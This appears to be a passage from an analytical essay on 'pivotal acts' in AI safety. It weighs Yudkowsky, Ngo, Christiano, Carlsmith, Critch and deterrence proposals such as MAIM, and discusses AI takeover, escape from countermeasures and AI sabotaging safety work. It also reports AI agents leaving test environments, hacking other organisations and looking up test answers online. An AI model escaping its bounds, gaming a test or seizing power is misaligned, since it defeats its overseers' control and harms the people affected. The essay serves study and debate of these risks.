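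AI already does some work of this kind. The same reader who reassessed *AGI Ruin* in 2026 described AI systems that read an application's entire source code overnight and test dozens of unusual cases. They do far more security work than the reader could, yet the reader can understand almost all of it. Checking one person's software this way is not strategically sufficient, but it is a real gain from labour and speed.

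Yudkowsky makes the good reply that a system of many weak workers need not be weak. Tens of thousands of experts who never sleep and can copy what they learn to one another might be very dangerous if they acted together. *W* should therefore apply to everything a project runs at once, and the whole may be unsafe even if each copy is safe. Whether the copies could act together against their operators depends on how the developers divide the work and what each copy can see.

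A second difficulty is that rivals may get the same AI labour a few months later. In that case, the labour has to help people who want to stop dangerous AGI more than it helps people who want to build it, and it isn't obvious that ten thousand years of general programming would do that.

Another critic of *AGI Ruin* thinks that resources and time, rather than intelligence, limit these acts. An AI could design new machines, but somebody would still have to set up the supply chains, build the factories and make the machines. If so, *N(t)* is not a fixed threshold that an AI passes by being clever enough. A superintelligence with an excellent plan might still finish too late, and a weaker AI might finish in time if its task needed no new factories.

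People have not ended the acute risk period, but that doesn't show that ending it takes more than human intelligence. This removes one reason for being sure that no pivotal weak act exists, though it doesn't identify one.

### An AI that can defeat other laboratories

Another argument from the comments on *AGI Ruin* concerns a laboratory that wants to stop its rivals, who have spent heavily on protecting their plans. An AI that can wreck those plans despite the protection can presumably also wreck the plans of the laboratory that built it. In particular, it could probably take complete control of the computers it runs on.

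The argument is persuasive for any task that involves overcoming resistance. If anything, the AI's own laboratory is an easier target than a rival, because the AI is already inside it. Unlike a rival, the laboratory can inspect the AI, limit what it knows, restart it from an earlier state, and carry out the last steps itself. However, these advantages are all forms of safety by design. They may raise *S(t)*, but they do not bring *N(t)* down to *W*.

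The argument has much less force against tasks that other groups would welcome. People can use a mathematical proof or a better lock for a data centre without first defeating anyone's security. But the developers who ignore such a result are the ones who need to be stopped. The task would therefore be enough only if nearly every developer wanted the result and the careless or hostile ones could not do harm without it.

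### Machines that destroy only hostile AGIs

The post *Is this a weak pivotal act* asks why tiny robots that eat evil AGIs and nothing else could not be the answer. These robots would leave harmless computing alone, whereas Yudkowsky's example of destroying every GPU would do enormous damage to it.

The questioner suggested that the proposal might fail because hunting for AGIs is too active to count as "weak", or because the robots would be illegal. The questioner also suggested that even an aligned superintelligence might not be able to make the robots accurate enough to avoid eating the wrong things.

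If the robots worked perfectly, they would stop every hostile AGI, and people certainly can't build them today, but the proposal fails the condition that the *AI* must be too weak to do great harm. Passivity and legality don't change this. The robots' effect on the world would be narrow, but the AI that designed them would have to invent a new technology that could get into any computer on Earth. The robots would also have to recognise a hostile AGI pretending to be friendly, and destroy it before it could defend itself.

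The worry about accuracy is closer to the main problem. Nobody can currently tell reliably whether an advanced AI is secretly hostile, and an AI that could check every system in the world for hostility would already have solved a large part of the alignment problem. Robots that destroyed all GPUs, by contrast, would only need to recognise a GPU. Making the act gentler therefore makes it harder, which raises *N(t)*.

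The questioner also expected other laboratories to like the idea, since they could build whatever they wanted and leave safety to the robots. If they consented, the AI would not have to break through their defences. But it would still have to defeat any hostile AGI they built by accident, and as their systems grew stronger, such an AGI might be cleverer than the AI that had designed the robots.

### How long the first developers have

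Every version of the argument assumes that the first developers have little time. Yudkowsky's estimate of three months to two years was a best case. Bensinger thinks humanity will very probably destroy itself within five years, and perhaps within three months or one year. He starts counting earlier than Yudkowsky, when a developer correctly recognises that it could build a working STEM-level AGI within a year.

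The closest thing to a measurement is the gap between the leading AI models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can't take back a model once it has published the weights. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. On December 3, 2026, the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

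Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests. Barry found a lag of six to seven months in computer security in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* analyzes 17 benchmarks and gives a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose contents are private. The gap there was smallest in January 2025, around the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

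These figures run from about three to ten months, within Yudkowsky's range and mostly in its lower half. His window begins only when somebody has an AGI that could become dangerous, so the figures don't measure it. They also compare only released models, so a company with a stronger unreleased model has a longer lead than they suggest. The difference between scores on public and private tests is a further sign that open-weight models may be less capable than their best-known scores imply.

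The window could be shorter if the leader's closest rival is another company with a closed model, which might be weeks behind instead of months. A thief who copied the leader's model would catch up at once. The window could also be longer, because a leader whose AI greatly sped up its own research might pull away from everybody. We can't tell from past gaps which of these will happen.

A longer window gives developers time to do more safety work before they attempt the task, which raises *S(t)*. It may also let them manage with a less capable AI, which lowers *N(t)*. For the task that needs 10,000 years of routine work, a project would need the equivalent of 5,000 skilled people to finish in two years. To finish in 93 days, it would need about 39,000, even if the work divided perfectly and the project spent no time checking whether its AI was safe.

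Governments could lengthen the window without any help from AI. The 2026 reader of *AGI Ruin* argued that training the leading models now takes so much hardware and so many people's cooperation that states could delay dangerous development for more than two years if they were serious. In that case, Yudkowsky's argument applies only if they fail to.

A plan to use AGI against competitors could also shorten the window. Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, warns in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that a laboratory known to be planning to burn the world's GPUs would frighten other laboratories, which might fear that it would destroy the world by mistake. They would then be more desperate to carry out a pivotal act first. The laboratory could try to avoid this by keeping its plan secret, but then it could not ask outsiders to check whether its AI was safe enough to carry out the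 plan.

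## Whether AI becomes useful enough before it becomes too dangerous

Much of the argument about safe tasks depends on the order in which AI systems gain their abilities. If they become excellent scientists while they are still bad at taking power, people will have time to use them to make the world safer at fairly low risk. If the two abilities arrive together, any AI good enough to help will already be dangerous.

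### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky expects AI to become useful enough and too dangerous at the same time. He thinks the methods that training finds for solving the hard scientific problems developers care about will also solve problems they would rather leave alone, such as how to overpower the developers. He illustrates this in item 8 of *AGI Ruin* with a system that drives cars. Nobody can build one that drives red cars well but can't drive blue ones, because any good method for driving a red car also works on a blue one. Developers might manage to make the system refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still have the skill.

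He explained the idea further in the first of the 2021 conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky. He regards solving a hard problem as a kind of search, in which the solver predicts the results of various actions, scores those results and looks for an action with a high score. On this view, designing a molecule and outwitting a government are both searches, and a system that is very good at one has most of what it needs for the other. His main example is humans, whose ancestors' brains evolved for tasks like chipping handaxes and dealing with other people. Humans later used the same kind of brain to prove theorems and design cars, although no part of it evolved for car design.

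Ngo thought an AI could understand the world much better than people do and still be much less "agentic", by which he roughly meant having large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them for a long time. Humans evolved in harsh surroundings and in societies that rewarded seeking power. Genes also pass on very little of what parents know, so each child has to relearn it, which favoured brains that could cope with unfamiliar tasks. An AI that learns by answering questions faces none of these pressures. Evolution did a lot to make people good at gaining power and very little to make them good at science, so Ngo expected an AI with Einstein's ability in science to be much easier to build than one with equal ability at taking over the world.

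Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but he thought Ngo would overestimate how much easier it was until he knew what the two abilities had in common. Ngo replied that ignorance can also make people treat separate abilities as one. Yudkowsky accepted this, and said that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears might well assume that any creature able to see could also hear. So neither could win the argument by pointing to the other's ignorance, and they turned to what a scientist has to do.

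### What science requires

Yudkowsky thought an AI that only proved theorems would plausibly be much easier to build without making it agentic, though he did not know how to build even that without killing everybody. He considered an AI that did science more dangerous for three reasons. People have to understand and judge scientific results, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. An AI scientist needs a model of the real world to form hypotheses about it. It also usually has to think up experiments, which means planning actions for their consequences.

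Ngo answered that an AI could do these things to a greater or lesser degree. An AI that studied a file of results from a particle collider, for example, would need to know little about the rest of the world and would not have to act on it. Yudkowsky accepted that this was safer than active science, but could not think of any pivotal act that consisted of analysing data from a collider the AI had neither built nor run.

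Ngo also imagined an AI that was brilliant at running experiments for a few hours or days but lost track of what it was doing within a week, because nobody had trained it to have a long-term memory. Yudkowsky counted such limits among the obvious precautions for a pivotal act, though he did not think all the precautions together would make such an act safe. A limit can also be looser than its designers intended. Yudkowsky recalled a language model that was trained on passages of about 380 tokens, or fragments of words, and then worked on passages of about 4,000.

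In a later conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that to invent nanotechnology, an AI would have to abandon generalisations that had worked before, find new ways to represent its questions, and work out which questions to ask. It could not learn this from a billion practice runs, because real tests are expensive and nobody can simulate the field well enough. He contrasted this with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which cannot invent or use such concepts. If an AI could do all of that, he asked, why would it fail to notice that the world contains humans, or the AI itself?

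Ngo found this fairly persuasive. It made him more sympathetic to the idea that general intelligence would suddenly increase what AI can do. But it also made him expect AGI to take longer, and he thought people would use the extra time to find increasingly clever uses for narrow systems. His reply has merit because Yudkowsky listed the abilities needed for nanotechnology, and AI might be able to do a less demanding task longer before it becomes dangerous.

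### Weak and excellent scientists

Ngo also argued from how similar people are to one another. He expected AI to become better at research than the least able people before it became an AGI. Those people also have general intelligence, and their brains work in much the same way as Einstein's. He thought it would be a strange coincidence if the limit of what narrow AI can do lay in the small gap between them and Einstein.

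Yudkowsky did not have to assume this coincidence, because he predicted that AI without much general intelligence would not match even a poor human scientist. Ngo called this a strong prediction. Yudkowsky admitted that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein was a little wider than he used to think, since Go programs had needed a couple of years to get from professional level to beating the world's best players.

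The gap also matters for safety. In the first conversation, Yudkowsky said that an AGI at the weak end would probably not destroy the world if it had trained only on subjects like mathematics, and that he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. He expected less than five years to pass between developers having roughly human-level AGI and having systems that could destroy the world if someone ran them on more hardware.

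Ngo and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a test on which they would bet differently. Ngo saw OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as some evidence that an AI could reason without being agentic. Yudkowsky thought that it combined huge numbers of memorised, shallow patterns, and that even a successor able to hold its own against an economics professor might only be repeating points from the internet. Publishing papers would not convince him either, because journals had accepted computer-generated nonsense.

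He was "pretty sure" that GPT-4 would not write reasonable science papers that were actually correct, and he mostly expected the same of a GPT-5 with GPT-3's design and more training. He could not rule out an AI that did good science by having 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, but it would surprise him. Ngo predicted that mathematics would turn out to be like Go, which AI had already mastered, and that shallow methods would be enough.

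Yudkowsky was right about GPT-4. His forecast about GPT-5 is harder to judge, because OpenAI changed its training methods as well as adding more training. Ngo was right that AI would make early progress in mathematics, but the way it happened should make him less comfortable. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) attributes many of the gains in mathematics and coding to reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries things and the training process rewards success. In 2021, Ngo said he would be much less optimistic if language models could not learn to reason without first practising tasks in complex environments of this sort. That was not quite the case, since GPT-3 could already reason a little without such practice. But developers now get much of the further improvement by rewarding results, and one would expect this kind of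 training to make an AI more agentic.

Developers also have a commercial reason to remove the limit on long-term coherence that Ngo hoped for, because customers will pay more for an AI that remembers its purpose for more than a week, even though one that forgets may be safer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, originally found that the length of the tasks leading models could complete was doubling every four months.

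### Useful in small ways first

Christiano's position in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to *AGI Ruin*, is closer to Ngo's. He expects AI to help with research, including alignment research, well before it is catastrophically dangerous. It would start by suggesting ideas, spotting problems with them and proposing changes. By the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly speed up work on alignment.

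Part of his reasoning is that AI is fast and cheap, so it could transform research before it understood most of the world better than people do. He also expects developers to train it on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those skills in large projects, at first with many people involved. That would reduce the need for any one system to come up with a brilliant plan.

He doubts that the first sign of danger will be an AI that can suddenly design nanotechnology, because its predecessors would have been able to do things only slightly less impressive. They could not easily have hidden this, since training favours systems that show impressive abilities. He also sees no sharp threshold at which an AI becomes "smart enough to improve itself". He thinks AI will get better at AI research gradually, as it will at other kinds of research.

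As for taking power, Christiano thinks that an AI with a humanlike mix of abilities would become superhuman at research and persuasion at about the same time, and that either could come first. But developers can influence the order by training the AI mainly for research, giving it research tools and having many copies work together, whereas an AI trying to manipulate somebody would often work alone.

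Most of these are statements of Christiano's views, without much argument. They are also less reassuring than they may sound, because he thinks that powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and that the time between weak and very strong systems may be short. AI would speed up work on capabilities as well as on alignment. He also claimed that AI would make human contributions to alignment obsolete before it needed a superhuman understanding of the world, but later withdrew that claim.

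Yudkowsky could accept much of this without giving up his argument. AI that doubles the pace of alignment research is very useful, but it does not stop a careless competitor unless the research succeeds in time and the competitor uses the results. Christiano rejects the demand for a single act that would stop such a competitor, and expects many smaller contributions to lower the risk.

### Carlsmith's sweet spot

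Carlsmith's name for the period that Christiano hopes for is the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". In this period, AI systems are capable enough to improve the three security factors radically, but they cannot disempower humanity given the countermeasures in place, which might include strong computer security and monitoring for escaped AIs. The AI may well *want* to take over, but it is safe because no attempt would have a significant chance of success.

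This range can therefore start below the level that a pivotal act requires and extend beyond the level at which an AI is passively safe.

A little arithmetic shows what determines how long the period lasts. Let *U* be the capability at which AI becomes useful enough for some purpose, and *D* the capability at which it could disempower humanity despite the countermeasures. If capability grows at a rate *v*, the time available is

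(D − U) / v

when *D* is greater than *U*. If *D* is not greater than *U*, there is no sweet spot. On an invented scale, suppose that *U* is 50, *D* is 80 and capability grows by 10 points a month. People then have three months. If they slow progress to 2 points a month, they have 15 months, and if they also raise *D* to 100 with better countermeasures, they have 25.

Carlsmith describes a strategy with five steps:

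1. Reach the sweet spot, or create it with better countermeasures.
2. Stay there for as long as possible.
3. Get the AI systems to use their abilities for safety work.
4. Do a huge amount of that work.
5. Hope that the situation is much better afterwards.

The strategy's fifth step has to end the acute risk period, and an AI can fit the definition of the sweet spot without making that step succeed. Carlsmith doubts that countermeasures alone could contain a fully superintelligent agent. So if people wanted to build one, they would eventually have to leave the sweet spot for what he calls the "spicy zone", where AIs could disempower humanity and people rely on them not to. The safety work has to make AIs trustworthy enough for people to enter that zone, or help people agree to stay out of it.

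Different uses of AI may have different sweet spots. Carlsmith suggests that an AI might be good enough to help rivals coordinate before it is good enough for alignment research. *U* would then be lower for coordination, so that work could start earlier and last longer. Early successes might help with the harder uses, either by slowing AI progress or by improving the countermeasures.

### Doubts about the sweet spot

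Carlsmith leaves open whether the range exists. AI could become able to disempower humanity at the same time as it becomes able to radically improve safety, or even earlier. The range might also be so narrow, or progress so fast, that people pass through it before they can do much. Even with plenty of time, they might be unable to get good work out of the AI, because they can't judge the work or because the AI sabotages it. They also may not know when they are in the range.

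If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a rate METR has estimated, AI will go from tasks that take a person one working day to tasks that take a month (20 working days) in about 17 months. Nobody knows whether AI becomes useful for safety work near the first level or dangerous near the second. If both are true, people would have less than a year and a half between the two unless they slowed AI development.

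Carlsmith sees the appeal of saving any slowdown for the period when AI can make the most of the extra time, but he is not sure that slowing down early would leave people less able to slow down later. An early slowdown might make a later one easier, since governments and companies would have practice in coordinating and institutions ready for it. He also thinks that people are right to be suspicious of a plan to race ahead until disaster is close and slow down only at the last moment.

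A commenter on the essay raised a further problem, which is that each developer has its own limits. A company may be able to deploy something very different safely in practice from what it could if it did everything right. The sweet spot also varies by developer, because an AI might be unable to escape from a careful laboratory but able to escape from one with weak security. Humanity's survival depends on both laboratories containing the AI, so the arithmetic has to use the value of *D* for the least secure developer that has the system.

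### Evidence from recent AI systems

In October 2026, Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, ran something close to a test of the red-car argument. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, because anyone can download the model. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81 percent of the tasks and a version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3 percent. The released version therefore improved on K3 by 47.7 percentage points, about five-sixths of the 57.2-point improvement without the cuts.

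Much of the gain probably came from a better general understanding of software, which helps with attacking programs as well as writing them. That supports Yudkowsky's view for programming and hacking, but it is weaker evidence about science and taking power, which are less closely related. The test was also imperfect, because K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training and may have kept any attack skills K3 already had. Removing data is still a worthwhile precaution, since it doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But it did not make the model harmless, and people who wanted a model that was better at hacking could download DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7 percent by Moonshot's count.

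Other recent events concern whether an AI will stay within the bounds of its task. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents left test environments and hacked other organisations' systems, and the European Union may soon investigate, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. In August, K3 also escaped from a test environment and looked for the test's answers online.

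A test is a very clear example of a bounded task, yet K3 broke its limits to get a better score, much as the broomstick flooded the workshop. An AI can do this without large-scale goals, so even if Ngo is right that it has none, its operators could still lose control of the task. The escapes are also evidence against the sweet spot, because countermeasures sometimes fail even against present systems. But they happened while humanity could still survive the failure and learn from it, as Christiano expected.

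The abilities of current AI are nonetheless uneven. Newsroom America reports that METR's latest study found some abilities still improving exponentially, but found models weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. This supports Ngo's general point, since an AI can evidently be superb at one kind of intellectual work and poor at another.

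But training may improve some dangerous abilities faster than some useful ones, because it works faster on skills that a computer can check. Hacking is one such skill, since a computer can check whether an attack on a program works. Choosing a good direction for alignment research is open-ended, so training improves it more slowly. Carlsmith worries that the abilities needed for safety work could come much later than those that speed up AI development. If the gap between checkable and open-ended work lasts, the sweet spot will come first, and perhaps only, for safety work that a computer can check.

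## Disabling the hardware needed for rival AI

The best-known example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs". An AGI would design tiny machines to find and destroy these chips worldwide. If this worked, it would stop both careless and careful developers.

Yudkowsky, who made the example of melting GPUs famous, uses it to show roughly how much power an AI would need to stop every other project, not as a plan. He calls it a mild overestimate of that power. If it were the easiest act that would work, it would be the right choice, and he could no longer say he doesn't advocate it. People at MIRI did discuss melting GPUs as a possible pivotal act, according to a participant who commented on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*.

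Yudkowsky also uses the example to test alignment proposals, asking how each would help to align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. He thinks many clever-sounding proposals fail this test, because the system they describe either couldn't do anything so powerful or would no longer be easy to align.

### What the machines would have to do

Yudkowsky thinks aligning an AGI to burn GPUs would be needlessly hard because the machines doing the burning would have to work in the open. They would spread over the Earth's whole surface, among people, bacteria and vital infrastructure, and nobody could list in advance everything they might encounter. The project also could not practise, because people would notice a failed attempt.

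The machines would first have to find the hardware. Large data centres are easy to see, but there are also GPUs in home computers, offices and warehouses. Suppose that one chip in a thousand survives and somebody collects them all. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every 8 months. At that rate, that person could match any training run possible before the attack after 8 × log₂(1,000) months, or a little under seven years. Their range of 5 to 14 months gives four to twelve years. Research would probably slow with so few chips for experiments, so these figures may be too low.

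The machines would also have to act everywhere at nearly the same time, or owners would hide their chips after the first reports. One critic compared the job with Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Its makers, probably two governments, knew exactly which equipment they were attacking, but the critic estimated that the worm destroyed only about a tenth of it.

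The machines would also have to spare everything else, and it is not obvious which hardware to target. Large numbers of ordinary processors can do some of the work of GPUs, so if the machines attacked only GPUs, rivals could use those processors instead. Attacking all powerful computers would wreck supply chains and much of the economy.

### Keeping the hardware destroyed

Even a perfect attack would not end the acute risk period if factories made more chips. Yudkowsky's version therefore includes machines that prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. He thinks this would suspend AGI development until someone chose to lift the restriction.

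During that time, chip designers could study how the machines recognise a GPU and design a chip that the machines would not detect. One reply was that a group able to build such machines could take further steps to keep its advantage. That is probably true, but the group's job would then never be finished.

Keeping rival AI hardware disabled is difficult to do as a bounded task. If the AGI designs machines that follow a fixed rule and then stops, its task is bounded, but engineers will eventually get round the rule. If the machines have to keep up with the engineers, an AGI must keep monitoring the world's chip industry, deciding which devices count as AI hardware and destroying them by force. One sceptic concluded that any act of this kind would require the AI team to become a world government. Destroying the existing hardware could be a bounded task, but it would only buy time. Continued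 enforcement might end the risk, but it has no natural limit.

### Acts of war that need no AI

One of Yudkowsky's three conditions for a pivotal weak act is that people can't already do it without the AI. Disabling the factories that make advanced chips probably doesn't meet that condition, because they are few, large and impossible to hide, and states with nuclear weapons could destroy them all. States also have less violent options. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a powerful state could cut off access to advanced AI chips for months or even years, because their supply chain is easy to disrupt.

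In 2021, when somebody suggested bombing every chip factory, a participant in the discussion objected that this would not be pivotal, because people would rebuild the factories within a generation or find better algorithms that let them build AGI on their old chips. Another replied that anyone who expected AI to kill everybody within six months to two years should certainly count ten extra years as pivotal, because the delay would give researchers five to twenty times as long to solve alignment.

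The ten-year figure is optimistic. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, existing chips would do about 33,000 times as much useful work after ten years. Attacking only the factories might therefore delay rival AI by much less time than it takes to rebuild them.

An AGI could in principle disable the chips that companies have already bought, avoid killing anyone, and keep enforcing the ban. Meeting those requirements is what makes the AGI so hard to align. A cruder version that didn't meet them would not need an AGI. States have not attempted it because it would be a monstrous act of war, and few governments believe that the danger from AI could justify one. So for this task at least, people mainly lack the will, and an AGI would let a small group act without everyone else's consent.

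### Power over more than GPUs

A group that could destroy every GPU against the wishes of every government would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to impose its will on the rest of the world. Christiano objects in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that many of Yudkowsky's examples use this power for a fairly limited policy, such as restricting powerful computers. The group could also use it to dictate a new world order, and existing states would be right to see the group as a threat to their existence.

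Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that if an AGI's machines could safely find and melt every GPU farm, having them melt other things, or threatening to, would probably not be much harder. The operators would then be choosing to limit the task to GPU farms, and people outside the project would have no way to enforce that limit.

The second part is a practical difficulty as well as a moral one. A reader asked Yudkowsky whether he expected a major government to back the project, since otherwise the nearest authorities would presumably arrest the team and seize the AGI. He answered that he didn't see how anyone could realistically get into the right position. The best he could imagine was Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, making an emergency pact with the government of Singapore. The reader doubted that a small state could keep such a system after destroying so much of other countries' property.

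Some people at MIRI answered the moral problem by saying that the group should end the immediate danger, make no other lasting decisions, and then hand the future to some healthier process that left room for moral progress. The group may well have done this. But other governments would have had to trust that it would, and governments seldom rely on a rival's good intentions when they believe their survival is at stake.

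Christiano also thinks that Yudkowsky compares the options badly. Persuading governments to restrict AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but Christiano puts its probability much higher than Yudkowsky's overall estimate of humanity's chances. Preferring a secret seizure of power would require extreme confidence about how governments work, and Christiano sees no sign that Yudkowsky has the knowledge to justify it. He adds that Yudkowsky underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world covertly, and how strongly governments would react.

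Doing nothing is also dangerous. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers a world in which developers learn to build AGIs that follow orders. If AI progresses fairly slowly, so that several groups are close together, an act to stop further AGIs would be risky or bloody. Without such an act, AGIs spread to more and more owners, and whoever attacks first probably wins. This is a reason to want somebody to control the spread of AGI, but it doesn't favour a laboratory over a group of governments.

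### Threatening to sabotage rival projects

If Christiano is right about how states would react, they might attack a project long before it could disable any hardware. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) build a policy on this expectation, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival seeking dominance through superintelligence would sabotage the project, and because every state would know this, none would make such an attempt.

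The methods range from covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres as a last resort. None of them requires an AGI, and they target one dangerous project rather than all the world's hardware. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree on the steps of escalation in advance, talk regularly about which projects they would not tolerate, and let each other verify what they are doing. Their main example of an intolerable project is one where AI systems design their own successors with no people involved.

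Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as a way to delay superintelligence for some years until states can move to a more stable arrangement. They respond to several critics who doubt that the delay would be long.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues, of the research organisation RAND, argue that a state gains little by giving in to the threat, since a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. A small calculation shows how far this goes. Let *B* be the value of success to the state, *K* the cost of the project, *s* the chance that sabotage stops it, and *L* any further loss that the state suffers if its rivals attack successfully. Compared with never starting, the project is worthwhile if

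(1 − s) × B − s × L − K > 0

With invented values of 100 for *B*, 5 for *K* and zero for *L*, the threat deters the state only if sabotage works more than 95 percent of the time. If an attack also brings losses of 50, a success rate of about 63 percent is enough. So the threat works only if sabotage almost always succeeds or the attack brings further punishment, and heavier punishments are more likely to start a war.

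Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the policy can be useful even if it does not stop the project. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting itself, which would leave less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would warn everyone else of its intentions.

Another critic, David Abecassis, suggests that AI systems might reach superintelligence within days or weeks of starting to design their successors, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years, and that states could set an earlier limit if necessary. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether any state could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China are only months apart. Jason Ross Arnold points out that states can't see each other's progress well and that sudden advances might surprise them.

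According to Hendrycks and Khoja, many of these complaints apply to any race to superintelligence, which would tempt states to attack each other whether or not they had adopted MAIM. That is a fair answer to Arnold, but it doesn't help if sabotage stops working. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better surveillance may make covert sabotage infeasible, and that projects may become very resistant to cyberattack. That would leave only the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. AI is likely to improve both surveillance and computer security, so this form of deterrence may weaken when it is most needed.

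The threats also have to be believable. North Korea built nuclear weapons even though stronger countries could have bombed its facilities. An AI project that is about to become decisive is much harder to recognise than a warhead, and a government that isn't sure what it is looking at will probably hesitate to start a war over it.

### The effects of planning such an act

Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, argues that a laboratory that planned to shut down its rivals by force would do harm even if it never succeeded. He uses "force" to mean any method that violates other people's property or the norms of public communication, including hacking, destroying hardware, manipulative media campaigns and threats.

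The trouble would begin with hiring, because the laboratory would need people willing to be hostile to the rest of the world. Such people would find it hard to work honestly with other institutions. As the team grew, they would begin to suspect newcomers of disloyalty to the plan. If they ever got a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could stop them.

Employees change jobs, so other laboratories would learn of the plan. People there would fear for their property and perhaps for their physical safety, since an attack on their machines might go wrong and hurt them. Critch expects this fear to make the laboratories race harder and take more risks.

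Critch offers these effects as predictions, without data. One relevant precedent is MIRI's older plan to build a world-altering "Friendly AI", though it did not involve burning GPUs. Wei Dai argues in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that the plan predictably inspired others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and made it harder for people calling for a pause to get attention. A commenter doubted this, thinking it more likely that DeepMind's Hassabis expected MIRI to fail to build powerful AI, and that Yudkowsky's talks about the importance of superintelligence had encouraged competitors more than the plan had. Critch's mechanism requires rivals to take the threat seriously, and in 2010 they probably had no reason to. A leading laboratory with the same intention today would alarm them much more.

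Critch accepts that if the world lets every AGI project continue, one of them will probably cause human extinction. He denies that the first group to build a safe AGI must therefore stop the rest itself, because long before it had an AGI, it would have other surprising systems to show influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation. He thinks humanity should develop the ability to disable hardware in an emergency, for instance with non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, in case an AGI escapes or an irresponsible country builds one. He objects only to AI laboratories planning this.

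Several readers thought this missed the point. One wrote that people consider pivotal acts because they imagine a world in which they are worried about AGI and most institutions are not, and that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another complained that Critch had listed the difficulties of acting alone without showing that they were worse than the difficulty of getting all the major governments to act together. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch answered that an act "can't come out of a vacuum", so anyone who weighs its consequences has to include the fear and panic that the preparations cause.

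### Whether gentler plans are really gentle

Critch wanted many institutions to make the world safe together. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* gives the example of a far more secure internet with a network of pulse emitters that would shut down any equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied more sharply in a comment, asking who would operate the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are. Vague plans sound less frightening, and nobody could tell whether Critch's was any gentler until he made it more definite.

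He was equally scornful of the idea that humanity as a whole should prepare to disable hardware. He suggested that Critch first try to get governments to ban gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, because that should be far easier.

Yudkowsky is right that a system able to shut down rogue AI anywhere must be able to override people who object, but some such systems would be more dangerous than others. Governments that announced the rules in advance and monitored each other would frighten people less than a laboratory acting in secret, and could correct mistakes more easily.

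Another commenter distinguished between making a laboratory's own actions safer and making the world safer. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, American regulators prevented the use of many tests. This reduced the risk of harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a laboratory that rejects pivotal acts may be less likely to cause a disaster itself but still leave the world more exposed to one. How much this matters depends on how likely a disaster is without a pivotal act, and Critch and his opponents disagreed widely about that.

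### The turn to international agreements

The case for acting alone relied heavily on the belief that governments would not act in time. MIRI has since changed its mind slightly. Since 2023 its main objective has been to get the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people (MIRI, 2024). Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, wrote in that strategy update that such an agreement would be so difficult that until recently MIRI had much more hope of stopping the spread of AGI with the help of an aligned AI.

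He said MIRI made the switch because it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the technical problem in time, and because the public and policymakers had responded to its warnings better than it expected. He still thought policy was very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to. In a footnote, his colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the decision because she thought MIRI would contribute more through research in the medium and long term. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) added that the halt should last for "a very long time", until the world had found some realistic way forward.

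Yudkowsky has moved in the same direction. In The Decoder's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” researchers warn*, he says he would call the book he had just published about the danger a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty to shut AI down. Anything less, he says, would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

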